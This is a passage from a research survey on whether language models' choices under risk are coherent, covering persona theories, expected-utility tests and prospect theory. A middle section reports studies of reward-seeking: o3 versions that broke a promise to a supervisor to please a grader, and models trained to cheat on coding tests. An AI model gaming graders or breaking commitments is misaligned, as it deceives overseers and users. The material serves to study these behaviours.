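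Marks and colleagues respond by distinguishing the character from its author. If someone in a novel says that water boils at 50°C, the novelist may want the character to be wrong or may not know any better. Neither possibility suggests that the novelist has stopped writing a character. On this view, a model that gets a sum wrong is still portraying a knowledgeable Assistant, but badly.

This explanation is plausible for arithmetic, but it could make the theory very hard to refute. If a chatbot accepts a 4% chance of $10 million and refuses a 10% chance, a defender of the theory can always say that the Assistant has a sensible attitude to risk and the model portrayed it badly. That claim needs independent support. For example, if the model makes the same mistake when it plays other characters, or when someone asks it directly which chance is larger, the fault probably lies in the model's abilities.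 If the mistake appears only when the Assistant chooses for itself, that is evidence against a coherent character making the choice.

### Agency outside the Assistant

Even if the Assistant is a character, something other than the character might influence what it does. Marks and colleagues describe a range of possibilities. At one extreme, the model has goals of its own and plays the Assistant to pursue them, as an actor who wants higher pay might have Hamlet argue for it. People who hold this view often picture the model as a shoggoth, an alien monster from horror fiction, wearing a friendly mask. At the other extreme, the model is like an operating system that runs a simulation, and any goals belong to the characters in it.

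An intermediate possibility is that post-training adds a router, a simple mechanism for choosing which persona to simulate. Marks and colleagues imagine a model with two personas, Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train the model to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to simulate an Alice who lies, or switch to Bob, who would be telling the truth. In the second case, the chatbot misleads the user even though neither persona is dishonest.

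The same could happen with gambles. If a router selected a cautious adviser for questions about savings and a risk-taking player for questions about games, the chatbot's choices might fit no single utility function even though each persona was consistent. Testing the two kinds of question separately would reveal this. Averaging the results would hide it by suggesting a moderate attitude to risk that neither persona has.

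One experiment shows that the Assistant's preferences can affect text that the Assistant is not writing. Marks and colleagues wrote a message in which a user tosses a coin to decide Claude Sonnet 4.5's next task. Heads meant a probability problem about dice, one of the tasks it most prefers, and tails meant a script for poisoning a city's water supply, one of those it least prefers. They stopped the message just before the result and had the model continue the user's words. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, the post-trained model favoured the preferred outcome, while the base model usually gave each side about 50%.

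This result counts against the view that a post-trained model is still only a neutral predictor of text, but it doesn't show where the preference comes from. The model may have taken on the Assistant's preferences as its own, the Assistant's traits may carry over to other characters, or the model may have learned to predict stories that go well for the Assistant. A fair coin has a 50% chance of heads whatever is at stake, so in all three cases, a researcher studying choice under risk who took the model's probabilities as its beliefs about the coin would also be measuring a preference.

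Marks and colleagues give two reasons to expect the Assistant to account for most of a chatbot's behaviour. First, post-training may mainly draw out abilities that the base model already has. Second, pretraining has already taught the model to simulate agents with many kinds of goals, and adapting one of them is easier than learning to pursue goals from scratch. They acknowledge that goal-directed behaviour does not require a persona, since networks have learned superhuman chess and Go through reinforcement learning alone, without personas. As developers do more reinforcement learning, goal-directed behaviour that does not come from a persona has more room to develop. Post-training grew substantially during 2025, and Marks and colleagues did not find that their theory predicted behaviour any worse that year, but they are unsure whether this will last.

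### Training that rewards pleasing the grader

In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, a grader scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The grader is often automated, for example a program that tests the model's code. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI investigated whether this training teaches a model to do whatever it believes the grader rewards, which they call reward-seeking. In an example from their shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a prompt asked a version of OpenAI's o3 for a random odd number but also contained stray data suggesting that a grader rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned about this data and answered 4.

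A reward-seeking model is usually hard to detect, because it acts just like a well-intentioned one whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. The researchers therefore had to create a conflict between what the grader rewards and what the developers want. Describing the conflict in the prompt is unreliable, since a capable model may suspect a test, so they trained the model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts to make it learn about the conflict the way it learns other facts.

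They trained two copies of each model. For one copy, the documents described a grader G that rewarded some feature f and another party D, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, that preferred the opposite. The documents for the other copy reversed these preferences. The measure of reward-seeking is

grader gap = rate of f (G wants f, D wants the opposite) − rate of f (G wants the opposite, D wants f).

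The opposing party is essential because models in early trials without one acted as if all the parties wanted the same thing. A change in behaviour therefore did not reveal whose wishes the model was following.

Højmark and colleagues tested four versions of o3 from successive stages of one reinforcement learning run, none of which had received safety training. Most of the features were harmless choices of programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Over 14 sets of coding tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour grew between the early and late stages. The results changed much less when the documents set two other parties against each other, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to authority in general.

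Another experiment tested honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor never to use a certain file-editing tool, which it then needed to complete its task. When the documents described a grader that rewarded completing tasks and leadership that wanted honesty, the late version of o3 broke its promise 87% of the time. With the preferences reversed, it did so 9% of the time. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap between the two conditions grew from 16 to 78 percentage points from the early version to the late one.

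To check the method, the researchers applied it to models whose aims they knew. In short programming tasks, it correctly identified whether a model had learned to please users, graders or OpenAI's leadership. It was less successful with the user-pleasing model in the other three sets of tasks, where the gap slightly favoured the grader. They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained in a way that made them cheat on coding tests. In short tasks, the average gap for one of these was 86 points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training. For the other, the gap was 15 points with the training and 2 without it.

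This is good evidence that o3 became more sensitive to the grader during that run, but weak evidence about chatbots in general. It comes from a single run and mostly from short coding tasks, and the versions tested, unlike a released product, had no safety training. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to reproduce the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. Olmo may not be reward-seeking, or the documents may not have had the intended effect. Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to make the method reliable, and they warn that a negative result on a new model is hard to interpret.

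### Why some traits spread during training

A habit such as checking for a particular error helps only in tasks where that error occurs, while working out what the grader wants helps in almost any graded task. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to argue that more varied reinforcement learning therefore makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It is meant to replace verbal arguments about these pressures with quantities that researchers can compare and test.

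A trait can also spread without being rewarded. A small simulation in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) based the reward only on the quality of an action, but traits that tended to accompany high-quality actions became more common, and traits that accompanied poor ones became rarer. In the same way, rewarding accuracy will make a model more cautious about money if its most accurate answers also happen to be its most cautious ones.

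How far a trait spreads depends on how common it is at the start. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), each batch of training strengthens a behaviour by an amount proportional to

π × Ā,

where π is the share of answers that show the behaviour and Ā is how much better than average those answers score. A behaviour found in 20% of answers therefore gets ten times the push of an equally successful one found in 2%. The report found that a model's behaviour after training on example responses helps to predict its behaviour after reinforcement learning, but that reinforcement learning can still change how common a behaviour is dramatically. Predictions were more accurate when they combined the starting frequency with the advantage in reward.

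This suggests that persona selection and reward may both shape the Assistant's behaviour. The persona affects which behaviours are common to begin with, and reinforcement learning then favours some of them. A defender of the persona selection model could treat reward-seeking as a trait of the Assistant, like that of a student who cares only about marks. But then, to predict the Assistant's choices, we would mainly need to know what is rewarded, as we would need to know the marking scheme to predict the student's.

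### What each account predicts about gambles

If the Assistant is a typical human character, its choices should resemble those of people in experiments. If training has instead taught the model to give correct answers, it should treat a gamble as a sum to be solved and choose the option with the higher expected value. These offers separate the two predictions:

| Offer | Expected value of the gamble | Typical human character | Model that solves the sum |
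|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of $100, or a sure $45 | $50 | Takes the $45 | Gambles |
| 5% chance of $100, or a sure $7 | $5 | Gambles | Takes the $7 |
| Even chance of winning $110 or losing $100, or no bet | $5 | Declines | Bets |

The human predictions for the first two offers follow from the certainty equivalents of Tversky and Kahneman's students, about $36 and $14. For the third, even the lowest estimate of loss aversion, 1.31, implies that people would risk $100 only if they could win at least about $131. Using several offers matters because the sum-solver is bolder than people on the first and third and more cautious on the second, so a general tendency to gamble would match neither column.

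The Assistant may not be a typical person, however. A careful professional might be more cautious than the students, and a character based on fictional computers might calculate expected values. The persona selection model makes a firmer prediction about how traits go together. If developers train a chatbot to give reckless medical advice that nobody requested, it should also accept more gambles, even if the training never mentioned money. If the users in the training examples asked for reckless advice, the chatbot's attitude to gambles should stay much the same. If the model were only doing arithmetic, there would be no reason to expect a change in either case.

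On that second account, wording should matter because a grader can mark answers to "Which option has the higher expected value?" as right or wrong, but not answers to "Which would you prefer?" The choices should therefore come closer to expected value when the question looks like a mathematics problem, and after more training on such problems. This is one reason to expect reasoning models and conversational models to differ.

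A reward-seeking model would use the dollar amounts only as evidence of which answer the grader will reward. Suppose it assigns a 70% probability to being in a mathematics test that rewards the higher expected value, and 30% to being in a safety test that rewards caution. If a good answer scores one point in either test, choosing the 1% chance of $10 million scores 0.7 points on average and choosing the $30,000 scores 0.3, so the model would choose the gamble. Dividing both amounts by 1,000 could change its choice only by changing the probabilities it assigns to the two tests. A hint that the grader rewards prudence could reverse the choice even if the gamble's odds and the dollar amounts stayed the same.

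Such a model would also give humanlike answers if it thought the grader was comparing it with people, so humanlike choices alone do not show that a humanlike character made them. The method of Højmark and colleagues could help to distinguish these explanations. Researchers would train one copy of a model on documents in which the grader rewards the higher expected value and users prefer the safe option, and another copy on documents in which the two are swapped. If the first copy gambled on 80% of offers like the first in the table and the second on 30%, the grader gap would be 50 percentage points, and most of the model's apparent attitude to risk would come from its beliefs about scoring.

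## Whether a model's choices fit one set of beliefs and one utility function

Before asking where a chatbot's attitude to risk comes from, we need to know that it has one. Suppose a chatbot always picks the first option listed. If a researcher lists a sure $30,000 before a 1% chance of $10 million, the chatbot will look very cautious. If the researcher reverses the order, it will look very bold, and with a mixture of orders it will look roughly indifferent. The usual formulas will give a number for its risk aversion in all three cases, although the chatbot ignores the money and the odds.

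A measure of risk aversion is meaningful only if the choices behind it are coherent. Researchers test coherence by checking whether the choices satisfy certain conditions and whether a utility function fitted to some of the choices predicts the rest.

### What the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem proves

In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out conditions on a chooser's preferences between gambles with known odds. In the usual modern version there are four:

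- Completeness: given any two gambles, the chooser prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: a chooser who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: a chooser who prefers A to B also prefers a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C, whatever C is. The same holds for any other odds.

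The theorem is that anyone who meets all four conditions chooses as if maximising expected utility, for some utility function. Their choices determine that function except for its zero point and unit, which are arbitrary, as they are for temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. The conditions don't restrict what people value or how much risk they like, so a reckless gambler and a cautious pensioner can both meet them. The theorem also doesn't imply that people calculate anything when they choose.

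The theorem takes the probabilities as given. Wilder, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, points out in an essay that a later theorem by Leonard Savage removes this assumption. Savage showed that someone whose preferences are coherent enough acts as if maximising expected utility under some set of probabilities, which we can then call their beliefs.

These theorems constrain choices very little unless we decide in advance which features of an option matter. A chatbot that always picks the first option maximises a utility function that values picking the first option. Wilder makes the same point about beliefs, arguing that we can rationalise any behaviour by attributing strange enough beliefs and preferences. So a test of coherence has to specify what should affect the choice, such as the prizes and the odds, and what should not, such as the order of the options.

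### Can others exploit an incoherent chooser?

The standard argument for obeying the conditions is that people who break them can lose money and get nothing in return. Suppose a chatbot manages a user's savings and prefers fund A to fund B, B to C, and C to A. If it holds A, it will pay $1 to swap A for C, $1 to swap C for B, and $1 to swap B for A. It then holds the fund it started with and has spent $3. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, note that the person who delegated the decision bears the loss.

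A similar argument supports independence. Many of Tversky and Kahneman's money managers preferred a sure $25,000 to a gamble, but preferred the riskier option when neither was a sure thing. A manager with these preferences might start with an option that pays $25,000 if the Dow Jones changes by at least 30 points, and pay $100 to switch to one that pays $75,000 if it changes by more than 35. If she then learns that the change was at least 30, her original option becomes a sure $25,000, and she pays another $100 to switch back. She has then spent $200 to get what she already had. If the change is under 30, both options pay nothing and she has lost $100.

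The main objection is that people can avoid these losses without maximising expected utility. If the money manager foresees that she will want to switch back, she can keep her original option, or take the bet and stick to it, as Michael Bratman's theory of planning would suggest. Either way, she loses nothing, although her preferences still violate independence.

Completeness is even harder to defend this way. Someone may be unable to rank a job in Paris against a job in Rome, even after the Paris employer adds $1,000 to the salary. No single utility function describes her, because it would have to rate Rome equal to Paris at both salaries. She might swap the better-paid Paris job for the Rome job, then swap that for the Paris job at the original salary. But she can avoid this by never accepting anything worse than an option she has already given up.

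A chatbot can follow such a rule only if it has a record of what it has given up. A single conversation contains that record, but a new one usually starts without it, so someone who spreads the trades over several conversations may still exploit the chatbot. Even if nobody exploits it, incoherence makes a chatbot harder to predict, because no utility function will summarise its choices.

### Why choices reveal beliefs and desires only together

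Suppose someone takes a sure $40 over a bet that pays $100 if event E happens. She may think E is 30% likely and value money linearly, which makes the bet worth $30 to her. Or she may think E is 60% likely and have square-root utility, which makes it worth $36.

Changing the prize may not separate a chooser's beliefs from its utility function. If a bet pays $100 when E happens and nothing otherwise, a chooser with linear utility who thinks E is 30% likely values it at $30, and so does a chooser with square-root utility who thinks E is about 55% likely. If the prize is $1,000, both value the bet at $300. Their valuations match at every other prize too, so no series of such offers can distinguish them.

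To tell the two people apart, we can offer each a choice between $100 if E happens and $100 if a fair coin lands heads. Since the prizes are the same, the curvature of utility makes no difference. The person who thinks E is 30% likely bets on the coin, and the person who thinks it is 55% likely bets on E. Once we know a person's belief, we can work out their utility function from their choices between gambles with stated odds. This method assumes that $100 is worth as much to the person whether or not E happens, which would be false if E were losing their job. It also assumes that they don't mind unknown odds, but Ellsberg's urns suggest that many people do.

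Researchers can also ask a language model for a probability directly. But the probability it states may be unrelated to its decisions, so they also need to test whether the two are connected.

### Separating preferences from errors

Even a chooser with stable preferences sometimes slips. Random-utility models allow for this by dividing the utility of each option i into a stable part and a random part:

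Uᵢ = Vᵢ + εᵢ.

The chooser picks the option with the highest total. Economists usually assume a particular distribution for the errors, which gives the noise rule that Wang and colleagues use for gambles.

Buchanan and Foster show that this description fits a language model exactly when it answers with a single token. Before a program picks the token, the model gives every candidate a score, called a logit. If "A" and "B" are the only candidates, the chance of picking A follows the same noise rule, with the scores as the utilities. The temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is, determines how much a difference in scores matters. If A's score is higher by 1, the program picks A 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, and 88% at 0.5. With open models, researchers can read the scores directly instead of estimating them from many choices.

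But this equivalence holds one prompt at a time, and doesn't guarantee that the scores will behave like one set of utilities across prompts. To find out, Buchanan and Foster had twelve models choose between investment portfolios without reasoning first. Each portfolio had an expected return and a standard deviation, a measure of how widely returns vary. On their indices, 1 means complete agreement with a condition:

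| A coherent chooser should… | Range across the twelve models |
|---|---|
| prefer a portfolio with a higher return and less risk | 1.000 for every model |
| avoid preference cycles | 0.857 to 1.000 |
| treat two identical portfolios alike | 0.000 to 0.836 |
| keep the same odds between A and B when a clearly worse C is added | 0.122 to 0.920 |

The last condition, known as the independence of irrelevant alternatives, comes from the random-utility model and is different from von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence.

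The models therefore responded sensibly to return and risk, but an option's position also affected their choices. Buchanan and Foster say that this does no harm when the portfolios are identical, since the user gets the same investment either way. It could matter when the portfolios differ but are almost equally attractive. For the tests of dominance and cycles, they cancelled out the effect of position by presenting each pair in both orders and combining the results, but a user who asks only once doesn't get this correction.

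They also checked their method on a model whose preferences they had set. They trained Llama 3.1 8B towards two levels of risk aversion, 0.0001 and 0.0045 on their scale, then estimated the levels from new choices and got 0.000087 and 0.00456. So the method can recover a stable attitude to risk when a model has one, at least for portfolios like these.

Longer tasks allow more kinds of error. Suppose a player in a fishing game can catch ten fish today and none tomorrow, or six on each day. A player that looks only at today will take ten, even if it wants the largest total catch. If we assumed that it planned perfectly, we would wrongly conclude that it didn't care about tomorrow's fish.

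*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) estimates preferences and errors together to avoid this mistake. Its utility function covers a player's own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment. Separate parameters account for players giving less weight to the future, looking only one step ahead, choosing imprecisely, repeating earlier actions and occasionally acting at random.

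Abels and colleagues fitted this model to language models' choices in three games about shared resources and collective risks. It predicted new choices better than versions that assumed optimal planning, and a version fitted to one game had some success predicting choices in the others. These predictions matter more than the fit to the original choices, because a model that allows enough kinds of error can fit almost any behaviour to some set of preferences. Abels and colleagues also found that preferences measured with standard questionnaires and choice tasks did not consistently predict how the language models played.

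### Utility Engineering

Early tests of whether language models choose consistently were narrow. Abels and colleagues cite a 2023 study of GPT by Chen and colleagues as one of the studies that found considerable economic consistency, along with effects of context. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues cite the same study in *Utility Engineering* (2025) as an example of experiments limited to a few kinds of choice, such as dividing a budget. They set out to test coherence on a much wider range of outcomes.

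They wrote 500 possible outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and had 23 models choose between pairs of them. A model had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers used both orders and repeated the questions to estimate how often each model preferred one outcome to another. They then fitted a random-utility model in which each outcome x has an average utility μ and a variance σ²:

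P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)).

Φ turns the standardised difference into a probability. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x 84% of the time.

In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples of outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected from a model choosing at random. The fitted utilities also predicted held-out choices more accurately in larger models. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that coherent value systems emerge as models grow. The results are strong evidence that large models don't answer such questions haphazardly, though a model that had learned a conventional ranking of good and bad events would also do well.

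They also compared the utility of each gamble with the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by probability. If receiving nothing has a utility of 0 and receiving $100 has a utility of 10, an even chance of the two should have a utility of 5. This holds for any attitude to risk, because the utility of $100 already reflects that attitude. The difference between the gamble's utility and the average was smaller in more capable models, even when the model had to supply the probabilities itself. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election was close to the average for the individual candidates, weighted by their chances.

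This result is informative because it compares two scales of utility that need not agree. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, gambles set the scale. If getting nothing has a utility of 0 and a 50% chance of $100 is as good as a sure $40, then $100 has twice the utility of $40. In *Utility Engineering*, the scale comes from how reliably a model picks one outcome over another. A chooser that never made errors would pick $101 over $100 as reliably as it picked $1 million over $100, so its reliability couldn't be used to measure the size of either difference. On average, the two scales were closer together in more capable models. That doesn't show that any model maximises expected utility, and an average is little help in deciding which theory best fits a model's choices between particular gambles.

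### Forced choices, wording and better versions of an outcome

A model that must answer "A" or "B" cannot answer that it has no preference. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) had 24 models compare abstract values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and also let them answer that the two were equal or that it depended. Between 48% and 100% of each model's answers were neutral.

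These questions differed from those in *Utility Engineering*, and post-training may teach models to sound balanced about values. Even so, forcing a model to choose can make incomplete preferences look complete. Mazeika and colleagues treat a model's decisiveness as evidence that its preferences are complete, but their method couldn't distinguish a real preference from a habit that determines the answer when the model has to give one.

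*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that models' choices remain coherent when the questions are translated into seven languages, the phrasing or option labels are changed, or unrelated text is added. Results from older questionnaires, by contrast, often changed with the language or the order of the questions. The paper also argues that the setting in which developers deploy a model changes its preferences. Both can be true, because a model's choices may fit one utility function when it is deployed as a tutor and a different one when it is deployed as a customer service agent.

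Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, argue that fitting a utility function to a fixed list of choices is too easy. If a model prefers a horse to a kayak, it should also prefer a better-trained horse to the kayak. They took 100 of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They had models choose between each version and 30 other outcomes, and checked whether a model chose the better versions at least as often as the worse ones.

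On average, the models kept to the full order in only 59.5% of cases. They chose the better of two versions of the same outcome 97.3% of the time when comparing them directly, but did not consistently follow that ranking when comparing a version with something else. Coherence also did not rise steadily with model size. Among versions of GPT-5.4 with reasoning turned off, Nano, the smallest, scored 25.3%, Mini scored 54.1% and the standard model scored 41.3%.

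The test is strict, however, because one small dip among the seven versions counts as a failure, so a chooser with a stable utility function and some random error would also fail. When Ajayi and colleagues fitted the closest curve that never falls, it explained 93% of the variation on average, so most of the choices moved in the right direction.

The test can also be too lenient, because a model passes if it ignores the improvements. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning scored highest, at 80.1%, but its choices changed little from the worst version to the best. A model that responded strongly to each improvement but made occasional errors could score lower. These results weaken the claim that a utility function found on one list of outcomes will extend to slightly different ones, but they do not show that the models lack preferences.

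Models can also be inconsistent when they judge someone else's preferences. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) had six models judge matters such as how much a person would pay for a particular flight, apartment or hotel. The answers contained large inconsistencies that no single utility function could reproduce. A model may therefore choose fairly coherently for itself but describe a user's preferences incoherently. A coherent ranking also does not necessarily motivate a model. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), seven models did no better work when the reward was an outcome they ranked highly.

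### Do decisions fit the probabilities a model states?

In most of these studies, the outcomes are certain or the researcher states the odds. When a model has to judge the odds itself, we can ask it for a probability and, in a separate conversation, for a decision. Smolin and Wilder found that capable models' probabilities and decisions predict each other well. In work with Yamin, Wilder tests the connection more strictly.

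Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, found a way to test whether a model acts on the probabilities it states, without assuming anything about its utility function. Suppose a model says that each of two patients has a 30% chance of heart disease, but diagnoses the disease only in the first. The difference could be random error. But if the patients it diagnoses turn out to be ill more often than others with the same stated probability, its decisions contain information that the stated probability left out, so that probability doesn't fully describe the belief it acts on.

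The researchers tested GPT-5 (at two settings), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical tasks. All 16 combinations of model and task failed, though mostly by small amounts. Adding a model's decision to its stated probability reduced the error in predicting the true diagnosis by about 5% or 6% on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and by 15% for Llama. Random variation in the stated probabilities might account for part of this reduction, since a decision can then provide information about the model's belief that is missing from its stated probability.

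They also checked whether higher stated probabilities of illness went with decisions that make more sense if the patient is ill. This clearly held in 9 of the 16 combinations, and only one, Llama on children's fevers, clearly violated it. But the stated probabilities were not always consistent with one another. If half of a group of patients have a symptom, and the chance of disease is 40% with it and 20% without it, the chance for the whole group should be 30%. The models' answers departed from this rule by much more than those of a simple statistical model trained on the correct probabilities. So a model can act roughly in line with its stated beliefs even if those beliefs are inconsistent with one another.

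Once researchers have a model's beliefs, they can work out what it seems to want. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, a second 2026 paper, Yamin and colleagues used the same models and similar tasks to estimate how costly each model considered a missed disease, a false alarm and a refusal to decide. They then counted how often its decisions were the best ones, given those costs and its stated beliefs:

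| Model | Costs the model says it uses | Costs inferred from its decisions | Inferred costs when the prompt includes its own stated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

The researchers chose the inferred costs to fit the decisions, which gives those costs an advantage over the models' own accounts of their priorities. Some models also refused to decide in nearly every case, which a very low cost of refusing easily explains. Even so, the models' own accounts predicted their decisions poorly.

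The last column shows that a model's choices can be coherent within one kind of prompt but not across prompts. When the prompt included the probability that GPT-5 had given earlier, its decisions at high reasoning fit a single utility function perfectly. But including the probability changed the utility function, and models now acted as if refusing to decide was worse than before. Restating a model's own belief in the prompt should not change its utility function.

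Models' decisions can also contradict their stated probabilities when the prompt gives the cost of each mistake. Suppose unnecessary support for a student costs 100 and failing to prevent a dropout costs 1,000. Offering support is the better choice whenever the chance of dropping out is above 100 / (100 + 1,000), or 9.1%. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, gave six small models problems of this kind from 20 datasets. When the models answered without working through the problem, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had just stated.

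The models' probabilities also changed when the payoffs appeared, by roughly 16 to 24 percentage points beyond random variation, although the evidence was the same. In expected utility theory, how bad a dropout would be affects what to do about it, but not its probability. A researcher who assumed fixed beliefs would mistake this shift for a difference in preferences.

The models contradicted themselves partly because they failed to calculate. When prompted to work step by step, three of the larger models contradicted themselves only 5% to 8% of the time. Training on correct decisions helped all six models, even on subjects absent from the training. But the models trained to answer directly had learned a procedure that still depended partly on wording. They made errors in 16% to 43% of cases when the payoffs came in an unfamiliar form, such as a bet instead of an insurance policy.

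Models' choices fit better in some other tasks. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) examined whether models accept contracts for tasks they might fail. In nearly all the decisions, models accepted when their stated chance of success was above a threshold and declined when it was below.

### Whether reasoning makes choices more coherent

Turning on reasoning usually raised a model's score in Ajayi and colleagues' test. GPT-5.4 Nano rose from 25.3% to 58.2%, and the standard GPT-5.4 from 41.3% to 58.6%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Nemotron 3 Super improved slightly, but GLM-4.5 fell from 79.5% to 70.7%.

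*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) uses a different meaning of incoherence, though its finding that models become more incoherent the longer they reason seems to point the other way. The researchers ran models at least 30 times on each question and divided their errors into bias, which pushes every answer in the same direction, and variance, which makes answers differ from run to run. Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. This share was higher on questions where models reasoned for longer, and in programming tasks where they took more actions.

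The share of error due to variance can rise even as choices improve. If reasoning cuts the total error from 40 to 12 and the part due to variance from 10 to 9, that share rises from 25% to 75%. Questions that prompt longer reasoning may also be harder. The measure doesn't test for preference cycles, so it doesn't contradict the finding that reasoning helps models rank outcomes consistently.

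## Whether expected utility theory or prospect theory fits models' choices between gambles

A model can choose coherently whether it is bold or cautious, so we can't predict from coherence alone which gambles it will accept. Several studies have compared models' choices with the predictions of expected value, expected utility or prospect theory, and their results seem to conflict. In one study, reasoning models choose almost exactly by expected payoff. In another, prospect theory fits eight of nine models best. In a third, prospect theory fits some models too poorly to be useful.

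Much of the disagreement between studies comes from differences in the gambles they used. Reasoning models usually pick the option with the higher expected value when they can work out which one that is. If the options have equal expected value, general caution or the wording of the question can determine the choice.

### Twenty models and three pairs of gambles

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave the same choices to 20 models and 360 people in the United States. They built all the choices from three pairs of gambles. The last column below applies Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates to each pair:

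| Option A | Option B | Expected payoffs | Choice by expected payoff | Choice by prospect theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of $100 | 34% chance of $96 | $33.00 and $32.64 | A | A, narrowly |
| 80% chance of $5,000 | A sure $3,500 | $4,000 and $3,500 | A | B |
| 10% chance of $7 | 20% chance of $4 | $0.70 and $0.80 | B | A |

Each pair also had a version with losses, such as a choice between an 80% chance of losing $5,000 and a sure loss of $3,500. The researchers varied the order of the options and asked for no explanation, a one-sentence explanation or a brief mathematical one. They presented the gambles either with stated odds or as lists of past payoffs. These variations produced 324 questions, and each model answered every question ten times.

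For each version of a question, Ge and colleagues recorded how often a chooser picked a given option, then correlated these frequencies between choosers. A correlation of 1 means two choosers' frequencies rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. Three reasoning models, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with a hypothetical chooser who always takes the higher expected payoff. Four conversational models, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, had correlations below 0.5 with this chooser.

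None of these seven models chose much like people. Claude Haiku 4.5 came closest, with a correlation of 0.42, and the reasoning models chose less like people than the conversational models did. People's choices had a correlation of only 0.14 with those of a maximiser of expected payoff.

That last figure depends heavily on the choice of gambles. Ge and colleagues suggest that it is so low because they picked pairs that emphasise how people depart from expected payoff. If they had offered a sure $10 or a 90% chance of $100, nearly everyone would have gambled, and so would any sensible model. With many such offers, people, reasoning models and the maximiser would look much more alike. The results show that the two kinds of model differ on these gambles, but with only three pairs, one of them almost a tie, they give little idea of how often the difference would matter elsewhere.

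Another weakness of the comparison with people is that Ge and colleagues treated the 360 people as one population. If half of them always took the sure $3,500 and half always gambled, the human figure would be 50%, which would match none of them. A model could therefore resemble many individual people and still correlate weakly with the group.

### Order, losses and explanations

The order of the options made almost no difference to the reasoning models' choices but often changed the conversational models' choices. People were much closer to the reasoning models in this respect. The result for the conversational models agrees with the position effects that Buchanan and Foster found in models that answer without reasoning.

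People also seemed less sensitive than conversational models to whether a question concerned gains or losses, even though prospect theory predicts such sensitivity. This result reflects how the study measured consistency. It counted a chooser as consistent if turning gains into losses reversed the preference between the two options. A chooser lost points by sticking with the same option, for example by preferring certainty both when it meant a sure gain and when it meant a sure loss. A maximiser should reverse, since an option that is better to win is worse to lose. But prospect theory, with the 1992 estimates, also predicts a reversal for all three pairs. Someone who takes the sure $3,500 as a gain and gambles to avoid losing it would count as perfectly consistent. People's high score is therefore no evidence against prospect theory.

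Asking for a one-sentence explanation moved most models' choices closer to the maximiser's. Asking for a mathematical explanation often moved them less, which is odd if explaining helps a model calculate. One reason may be that the prompt asked for the choice "plus" an explanation, so a model could choose first and explain afterwards. Ge and colleagues did not separate the effects of explaining before and after choosing. More than half of the reasoning models hardly changed with either request, while Claude Haiku 4.5 moved further from the maximiser with both.

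### Stated odds and histories of outcomes

People often choose differently when they learn the odds from experience instead of reading them. Ge and colleagues tested a simpler version of this with models by replacing the stated odds with a record of 20 or 100 past payoffs for each option, drawn at random according to that option's odds. An 80% chance of $5,000 might appear as a list with sixteen payoffs of $5,000 and four of nothing. Ge and colleagues call the resulting change in behaviour the description-history gap.

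The gap was large for the conversational models, which became much less like the maximiser and somewhat more like people. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 changed little, and Gemini 2.5 Pro changed more. People, by contrast, came closer to the maximiser when they saw histories, so some of the increased resemblance between models and people came from a change in the people.

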